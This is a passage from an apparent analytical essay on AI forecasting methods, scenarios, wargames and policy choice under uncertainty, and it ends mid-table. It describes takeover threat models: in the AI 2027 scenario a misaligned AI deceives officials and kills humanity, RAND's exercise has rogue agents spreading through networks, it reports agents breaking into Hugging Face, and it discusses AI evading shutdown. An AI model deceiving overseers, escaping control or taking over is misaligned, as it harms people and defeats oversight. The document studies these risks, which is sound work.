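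Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation largely determines who gains power. They base this on their interviews and reading. The grid doesn't support it, because all four outcomes appear both with one leading developer and with several. They acknowledge that the interviews, mostly with AI specialists, may have left blind spots.

A survey for the Council on Foreign Relations shows why a range of scenarios can be more informative than an average forecast. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from mid-2026, mostly from North America. When asked who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, 46 per cent leaned towards two or three actors and 54 per cent towards dozens. Only 10 per cent gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so a plan based on the average would prepare for an outcome that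 few respondents expect.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes one possible course of AI development month by month. It draws on projections of computing power and AI ability, and on about 25 simulation games. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its best models. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding and then most of its research. By autumn, researchers have evidence that the newest system is misaligned, and the Chinese project is only months behind.

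The story then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company leaders and officials decides to keep using the system. The system's successor gains the government's trust, gets robots and factories built, and eventually kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and returns to systems whose reasoning people can read. This produces a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which gives a handful of people enormous power. The United States makes a deal with China, and humanity survives.

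The authors aimed to be accurate and did not intend the story as a recommendation. They later explained that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, since someone could give 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, and still have a median of 2030 or later.

The strongest criticism concerns the few months in which AI research accelerates, because almost everything afterwards depends on them. If experiments take longer than the scenario assumes, or AI needs years of practical experience to become generally capable, the committee's decision moves from 2027 into the 2030s. That would give governments time to change the law and other companies time to catch up. Others have graded the scenario's early predictions, but even accurate predictions about 2025 would be weak evidence for its account of this later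 stage.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think people should do. The plan starts from Daniel Kokotajlo's view, given in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths through it is safe. In Plan A, the main turning point is an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

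A story like this can show which steps a good outcome needs and in what order, but not that governments would take them, and here the hardest step comes early. If the agreement begins in 2027 and has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts until 2040 is 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.8 per cent.

Hidden projects would also need fewer chips as software improved, so a delay this long requires strict limits on algorithm research as well as on data centres. Critics can fairly object that such limits could require intrusive surveillance, and that the institution enforcing them might be hard to remove. Kokotajlo's case for accepting these risks depends on his claim that the alternatives are more dangerous.

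### Why detail can mislead

Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. Every added detail makes the story less likely, but it may seem more believable because the reader can picture how one event leads to the next.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario included the first group's and so could not be more likely.

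The steps in a good scenario are not independent, which makes the whole story more likely than if they were. If the first of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 50 per cent chance. Adding dates makes the story less likely. If each of ten events has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the month the author names, the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 170,000, assuming independence. A story like *AI 2027* is therefore unlikely to come true in every detail, and one wrong month does little to refute it.

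People who write scenarios reply that the purpose is to find contradictions, so the probability of the whole story doesn't matter. Someone may believe both that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in a year and that a treaty will make the transition safe. If she writes out the events month by month, she has to say when negotiations begin, and she may find that the treaty comes after superintelligence. A general statement such as "governments will respond" hides this problem.

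That is a good defence of the Centre for Future Generations and RAND, whose scenarios carry no probabilities. It is weaker for *AI 2027*, which did aim for accuracy. Even without probabilities, a vivid story can make its outcome seem more likely than a duller one that nobody has written about. Presenting contrasting stories reduces this effect, as does asking readers to estimate how likely the key steps are before they read the ending.

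### How the games work

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises take two hours and need no preparation from players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, question an expert, discuss the options and recommend a response. In a second turn, they receive news from later in the crisis. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the exercise is better at showing how people reason about a crisis than how their decisions would change it.

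In Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks around the world. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they prioritized finding the source quickly. They also wanted backup systems for power and communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that uncertainty about the source of such an attack is realistic.

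*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another exercise, Two Moonshots. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

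*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials can put pressure on its developer until the second turn, when an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes free to download. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced before they could respond. They also had no independent way to check the developer's claims about the risk.

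*Intelligence Rising* gives players more freedom. Teams run governments and AI companies, choose which research to fund and what other actions to take, and can make or break agreements. Facilitators then judge what happens, and the results shape the next round. Gruetzemacher (2024) reports patterns that facilitators noticed over 43 games. Players often made international agreements that proved hard to keep, cybersecurity strongly affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. But some of these patterns may come from the rules and the facilitators' judgements. If facilitators expect secret projects to undermine treaties, for instance, treaties will often fail in their games.

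### What players' choices can show

Players' behaviour is weak evidence about what leaders would do. A player who recommends a strike on a data centre risks no lives and will not have to face voters. RAND asks players to represent the interests of their assigned office, but not to imitate anyone who has held it. Real leaders also have advisers, secret intelligence and often more than two hours to decide. Some might be more cautious than the players, and others less cautious because they fear looking weak.

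The number of games is small too. If all four groups in Robot Insurgency had recommended the same response, the result would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with only 47 per cent of similar groups doing so. With six unanimous groups, that figure would rise to 61 per cent. In Two Moonshots, the recommendations followed what players already believed about AGI, so an organiser who invited different people could easily get a different result.

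Researchers could learn more about decisions by changing one fact at a time. They might randomly assign some groups to a game in which China is two months behind and others to one in which it is two years behind, then compare how many groups recommend a pause. With enough groups, this would show whether the size of the lead affects players' choices, though it would not show that a president would react the same way.

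Games are better evidence about what governments lack. If senior officials can't say who has the authority to shut down a dangerous model, that gap exists even if they would act differently in a real crisis. The European exercises also exposed a lack of thresholds and independent testing, which governments can start to fix without knowing which scenario will come true.

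## How the methods compare, and how well they have done

The table compares nine ways of assessing advanced AI, which have different strengths. Games, for example, can reveal that a government has no plan for shutting down a dangerous model, but they are a poor way to estimate how likely the government is to need one.

| Method | Question it can answer | What it needs | Typical error | Has anyone tested it? |
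|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | What do specialists expect, and how is opinion changing? | A representative sample and careful wording | Answers change with the wording | On near-term milestones, not on AGI |
| Forecasting platforms | How likely is a precisely defined event? | Clear conditions and active forecasters | The conditions miss what people care about | Often on short questions, not on AGI |
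| Trend extrapolation | When will a measured quantity reach a given level if the trend continues? | A long, consistent series of measurements | The trend bends, or the measure stops reflecting real ability | Often, over a year or two |
| Growth models | How does growth depend on particular assumptions? | Estimates of a few key quantities | Precise results from guessed inputs | Against past growth, not explosive growth |
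| Probability decomposition | Which step of an argument matters most? | A probability for each step, given the earlier ones | Treating linked steps as independent, or leaving out paths | No |
| Game theory | What do the incentives push each side to do? | The players, their options and their payoffs | Wrong payoffs, or treating a country as one player | In other fields, not on a race to AGI |
| Scenarios | Do these beliefs fit together, and where would a policy fail? | Several contrasting stories | A vivid story seems too likely | Rarely, though *AI 2027* is an exception |
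| Historical analogy | What happened in similar cases? | Several comparable cases, including failures | Choosing cases that suit the conclusion | Rarely |
| Philosophical argument | What would count as a good outcome, and does a conclusion follow? | Explicit premises | A false premise that nobody notices | Only by counterexample, not by prediction |

Historical analogy is easy to misuse, because the choice of case can largely determine the conclusion. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the last fifty years of computing. The nuclear comparison supports strict safety controls, and the industrial one supports retraining and wage insurance. The computing one suggests that a few companies will dominate production even though almost everyone uses the product. He argues that institutions eventually absorbed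 every earlier upheaval, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a civilisation that survived its upheavals can look back on them. More usefully, he proposes tests of whether the comparisons still hold, such as whether AI systems start to improve their own training without human oversight.

Probability decomposition can hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has looked at the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and giving both figures is more honest than picking one in between. Carlsmith's range of about 1 to 40 per cent for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is informative in the same way, although a range that wide may not help an official choose between two policies.

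### Three methods applied to a two-year delay

Suppose the US government is considering whether to make its leading developers delay AGI by two years, so that researchers have more time to work on alignment. The risk figures below are invented.

Probability decomposition shows where the benefit of a delay would come from. Suppose that without a delay there is a 40 per cent chance that researchers fail to solve alignment in time, and a 40 per cent chance that such a failure leads to catastrophe, so the total risk is 16 per cent. If a two-year delay cut the chance of failure to 30 per cent, the total risk would fall to 12 per cent. That reduction depends on what researchers do with the extra time. If they can learn little until they have more advanced systems to study, the delay achieves almost nothing.

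This assumes that rivals wait too. If a less careful rival carries on and reaches AGI first, suppose the risk rises to 22 per cent. With a probability q that the rival waits, the delay reduces the risk only if

12q + 22(1 − q) < 16, so q > 0.6.

Game theory helps estimate q. A rival that sees a large prize and little danger will keep going, so q is close to zero if the United States simply announces a delay. If both sides fear a catastrophe, the rival may wait as long as it trusts the Americans to do the same, and inspections could create that trust. The government should therefore compare a mutual, verified delay with a unilateral one, because they could have opposite effects.

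Neither calculation shows whether reducing the risk by 4 percentage points justifies a two-year delay, which is partly a philosophical question. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 12 million more people die because of the delay. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 4 points saves 320 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.15 points, or by more than 1.5 points if AGI would have prevented every death. Counting future generations would usually lower these thresholds. Someone might still object that the delay harms the people who die during it while others benefit, and estimating the risk can't resolve that objection.

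### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of forecasts about human extinction ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some experts on particular risks and the rest superforecasters. They made forecasts alone and in teams, over four stages. Many of the questions would take decades to resolve, so the institute also paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

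The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt free to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Participants have offered a more ordinary explanation, which is that they argued through written comments, often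 waited more than a week for a reply, and found many of the notes they read hasty. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that this kind of discussion fails to produce agreement, but weaker evidence that other kinds would fail too.

The expert median may be higher than that of a random sample of AI researchers. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

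Wording may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities. But even a tenfold effect on the experts would be bigger than the gap between the two groups.

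### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that resolved within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups clearly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
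|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four of these results. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios.

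Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group median was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat the trend rule either. According to the institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or rare events that did not happen. That success would not carry over to AI risk, because a rule that predicts no catastrophe will be right every year until one happens.

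### Why short-run skill may not carry over

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between this accuracy and forecasters' estimates of existential risk. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on long-run forecasts is slow and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

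It takes many questions to test forecasts of low probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.38 per cent chance of happening, and another gives each a 3 per cent chance. If none of them happens, the first forecaster looks better, because that result had a 68 per cent chance if the first forecaster was right and a 5 per cent chance if the second was. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

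People can also agree about the next few years but disagree about what follows. The forecasters most worried about AI and those least worried gave similar answers to 45 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. If two people both give a model a 70 per cent chance of passing some test by 2027, the result cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

Skilled forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections and wars, which have many precedents. For the arrival of superintelligence, forecasters first have to decide which events count as similar, and their track record is little evidence of how well they will make that choice.

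Short-run results can still indirectly affect estimates of long-run risk. Someone who thinks the risk this century is low because AI will advance slowly should raise their estimate after the Olympiad result, but someone who already expects rapid progress and thinks AI will be easy to control has much less reason to do so.

### What would change sceptics' minds

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, many of them recommended by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their estimates.

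In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, which they had not learned about from the sceptics.

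One of the most informative events would be a finding by METR, formerly called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened by 2030 would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair of disagreeing participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would suggest that important new evidence had appeared.

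The two groups disagreed mostly about later events. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there.

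The gap was much smaller over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Part of this agreement comes from the wider range of outcomes, so it does not prove that the groups differ only about timing. The forecasts for 2100 counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Carlsmith would also count a peaceful AI takeover that kept billions of people comfortable but powerless, so the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is not directly comparable with his estimate.

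Small changes of mind are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done so. About 34 per cent reported a change in belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The institute's study, also published in a journal as Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), suggests that more evidence about near-term AI will narrow the dispute only slightly.

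### Forecasts of AI in 2025

People who follow AI closely have done better on questions about the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey's median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Respondents overestimated progress on a coding test (a forecast of 88 per cent against a result of 80.9) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82).

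They predicted AI's effects outside these tests less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. Cotra, who finished third, made similar mistakes. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

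Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the next year about as accurately as those who expected them later. Again, short-term accuracy was little help in judging who was right about AGI.

### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027, the most detailed scenario, has also had the most detailed grading, though its own authors did it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged across categories to keep computing from dominating the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

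The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a coding test would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. However, the scenario had put its leading company three to nine months ahead, while the leading American companies were actually within two months of each other.

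A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which version of the prediction is used, as METR's time horizon shows. Progress on that measure was slightly faster than in a central run of the forecasting group's timeline model that matched the story. But it was only two-thirds as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error, so grading against that curve would make AI look far behind schedule.

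In the story, AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would take 32 to 49 months, putting it between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that one year's pace will continue, although the story's central claim is that AI research will accelerate.

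Forecasters who grade their own predictions may judge them generously, especially the qualitative ones, but the group published its scoring in a spreadsheet that others can check. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the grading and company valuations were roughly on track. The scenario's general direction has held up well so far, but its predictions about 2025 did not test whether AI would pursue its own goals or take over from people.

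Supporters also point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors praises it for getting nearly everything right, but admits some misses, such as a predicted wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. The record is impressive, but people noticed it because it succeeded. If 50 people had each written such a scenario with a 5 per cent chance of doing as well by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 92 per cent.

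In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. A fair grader should therefore judge AI 2027 mainly on the direction and speed of events.

### Why the methods are hard to validate

No one can grade forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed forecasts. People tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Many recent forecasts give a much shorter wait, but departing from the old pattern doesn't make them correct.

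The tests that forecasters rely on also become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to human experts' 90 per cent. Once the leading models all score in the high 80s, the test can no longer show which is better or how fast they are improving. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. When researchers in one study removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing text correctly 57 per cent of the time.

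Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce two of the most influential models, Cotra's model of computing needs and Davidson's model of takeoff, although critics have examined some of the assumptions. In fields such as climate science, competing teams build separate models and compare them. The faulty curve that accompanied *AI 2027* shows why AI forecasting needs similar checks.

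Many forecasters have a stake in the answer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Anthropic, which benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon, has predicted it for late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6 per cent. A stake does not make a forecast wrong, and Anthropic deserves some credit for naming a date early enough for others to hold it to account.

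Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the whole industry, because each company feared falling behind it. A forecast that AGI is near could likewise attract money that brings it closer, or frighten governments into slowing it down. This makes forecasts harder to grade, because a warning of disaster in 2029 will look like a mistake if it leads governments to prevent the disaster.

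Given these problems, Sarma and colleagues put most trust in measured growth in computing power and investment and in the general shift towards earlier dates, and little in any particular year.

Their own report needs checking too. Language models from three companies with a stake in the subject (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of it, and the researchers' checks missed at least one inconsistency. In the summary, high-level machine intelligence means outperforming people at every task, but in the methods chapter it means doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The second standard is much easier to meet, so anyone who uses the dates the report takes from surveys should look up the original survey question.

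## Choosing policies when the assessment is uncertain

Months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement between people who fear AI and people who don't, so officials will probably have to choose policies before forecasters agree on the odds. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". Officials can still make some of these decisions well, because the same policy may be best across a wide range of probabilities.

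### A choice between three policies

Suppose a government doesn't know whether superintelligence will follow AGI within two years (the fast world) or after twenty (the slow world). It could prepare fully now by licensing every large training run and moving much of its research budget to safety, or it could wait. It could also build the ability to act later, without restricting anyone yet, by hiring specialists, passing a law it can activate in an emergency and testing ways to monitor data centres. The table gives each policy an invented score in each world, where higher is better.

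| Policy | Fast world | Slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Build the ability to act later | 50 | 95 | 10 |

A policy's *regret* is the gap between its score and the best score available in the world that turns out to be real. Waiting scores 0 in the fast world, where full preparation would have scored 60, so its regret there is 60. Full preparation has a regret of 20 in the slow world, because the government imposed restrictions it did not yet need. Building the ability to act later is never the best policy in hindsight, but its regret never exceeds 10. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small can choose this policy without using probabilities.

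Probabilities often lead to the same choice. If p is the chance of the fast world, the expected scores are

- prepare fully now: 80 − 20p
- wait: 100 − 100p
- build the ability to act later: 95 − 45p.

The last is highest when p is between about 9 and 60 per cent. An official who puts the chance of the fast world at 15 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore support the same policy.

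The scores depend on many assumptions. The 50 depends on the government recognising the fast world in time and on its emergency powers then working almost as well as full preparation. The 95 depends on those powers being cheap to build. If building them lowers the score by another 10 points in both worlds, the policy scores 40 and 85. Its largest regret is then 20, no better than that of full preparation, and at every value of p one of the other two policies has a higher expected score.

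The choice also depends on the score of 0 for waiting. Someone who thinks waiting in the fast world would probably end in extinction might score it at −900. Building the ability to act then beats waiting once p is above about 0.5 per cent. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, and that the harms of overreacting are easy to overlook. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow may shut out start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

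The table also treats p as fixed, but a policy can change it. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre notes that an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project might spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, but could let China get ahead. A government that prepares by taking over its leading AI companies might make the fast world more likely.

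Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret can also produce odd results. Suppose a fourth policy is added, a total halt to AI research, which scores 90 in the fast world and 10 in the slow one. The maximum regret from building the ability to act rises from 10 to 40, while the maximum regret from full preparation rises only to 30. Under this rule, the government should now switch to full preparation, even though neither policy has changed and the halt would be rejected for its maximum regret of 90. Regret is useful for spotting disastrous mistakes, but it shouldn't be the only rule.

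### When keeping options open fails

The ability to act later is worth little if the response comes too late. Let c be the chance of that in the fast world, and suppose the policy then scores 0 instead of 50. Its average regret in the fast world is

60 − 50(1 − c) = 10 + 50c.

If c is above 20 per cent, full preparation has the smaller maximum regret. If c is 50 per cent, building the ability to act has the highest expected score only when p is between about 17 and 30 per cent. An intelligence explosion hidden inside one company is the clearest case where c could be high.

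Options can also disappear slowly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so. Suppose a hospital system lets AI read all its scans and stops training radiologists. If 8 per cent of its radiologists leave each year, half will be gone in a little over eight years. The managers could still legally switch the AI off, but they would not have enough radiologists to replace it.

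*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that the leaders of an American government project should be able to abandon a rapid push for AGI if they receive compelling evidence that it cannot be done safely. It recommends preparing for this with procedures for an emergency pause and plans for high-stakes diplomacy with adversaries. These would help, but the people judging the evidence might have staked their careers on the project. It would be safer if outsiders decided before the project begins what counts as compelling evidence.

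Delay can itself cause harm. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images are suffering now, and a government that studies the problem for two more years keeps its options open while they continue to suffer. Waiting for information makes sense only if the information could change the decision and is valuable enough to justify the harm in the meantime.

### Triggers

A *trigger* is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a prepared response. For example, a law could require a company to admit government inspectors within 30 days of its AI starting to do half of its research.

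Triggers can help people who disagree about forecasts to agree on a policy. IFP points out that some of the dispute about slowing AI research comes from different predictions about how far automation will go. A manager who sees a 5 per cent chance of crossing a threshold sees only a 5 per cent chance of having to carry out the response, while someone who thinks companies will certainly cross it gets the protection they want.

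Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans based on long timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

Both are hard to measure, and the choice of tasks alone can move the software trigger by a year. Suppose the trigger requires AI to succeed on half of all tasks that take a person 80 hours. In METR's tests, the best models could handle tasks of about a working week in November 2026, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months they would reach 80 hours in about March 2027. But OpenAI's record on real research tasks suggested a limit of about three hours in October. That is 4.7 doublings short of 80 hours, so at the same rate they would get there in about March 2028.

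Companies could also manipulate the research trigger. If AI does 60 of a laboratory's 100 tasks and people do 40, the automated share is 60 per cent. Managers could lower that to 43 per cent by splitting each human task in two, without changing anyone's work. Counting hours or costs instead of tasks would make this harder.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose systems become dangerous when they can do month-long tasks, or about 167 hours of work, and a government needs nine months to respond. If the length of the tasks systems can do doubles every four months, it grows 4.8-fold in nine months, so the trigger should be set at about 35 hours. A trigger at 80 hours would leave only about four months.

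Sarma and colleagues advise against making the responses automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and attracted users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues would instead use milestones to guide regular reassessment. That reduces the risk of a badly chosen response but brings back some of the delay that triggers are meant to remove. A sensible compromise would be to automate easily reversed steps, such as inspections and extra reporting, and let officials decide on the rest after seeing the results.

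Some preparation has to start before a trigger is reached. A government can delay paying for retraining until people lose their jobs, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the programmes.

### Strategies for a country

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes ways to preserve America's lead in AI technology. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) argues that this is not a full national strategy, because the gains in power will come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the military. The paper sets out six archetypal strategies to widen the debate, and it identifies several "no-regret" steps as a foundation.

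In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry harder to damage and develop counters to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the transition to a trip down unmapped rapids, where the crew only partly controls the boat and surviving is a large part of the task.

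The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, people feared that a surprise attack could disarm one of the superpowers, but by the late 1960s enough weapons would have survived such an attack for leaders to take their time. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI competition to leave similar room for mistakes.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that countries should count AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI adds 5 per cent a year to one country's output but accidents take away 2 per cent, while a more careful country gains 4 per cent and loses 0.5 per cent. If the two economies start at the same size, the careful country's will be about 16 per cent larger after 30 years.

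*AI 2040: Plan A* instead proposes that governments commit to a slowdown. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause development of new models but keep using existing ones, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Until 2039, they limit AI to the level of top human experts while researchers work on alignment. The plan gives up the option of racing but lets people wait to build superintelligence until they know how to control it.

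Suppose an American company tells the White House in 2027 that AI now does 60 per cent of its research. Each of these strategies seems to imply a different response, described below.

| Strategy | Likely response | Most likely to be wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Win the race | Give the company more chips, electricity and protection from spies | Nobody can control the resulting AI, or a rival attacks the project |
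| Spread AI through the economy | Keep the focus on helping other organisations adopt AI | The first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage |
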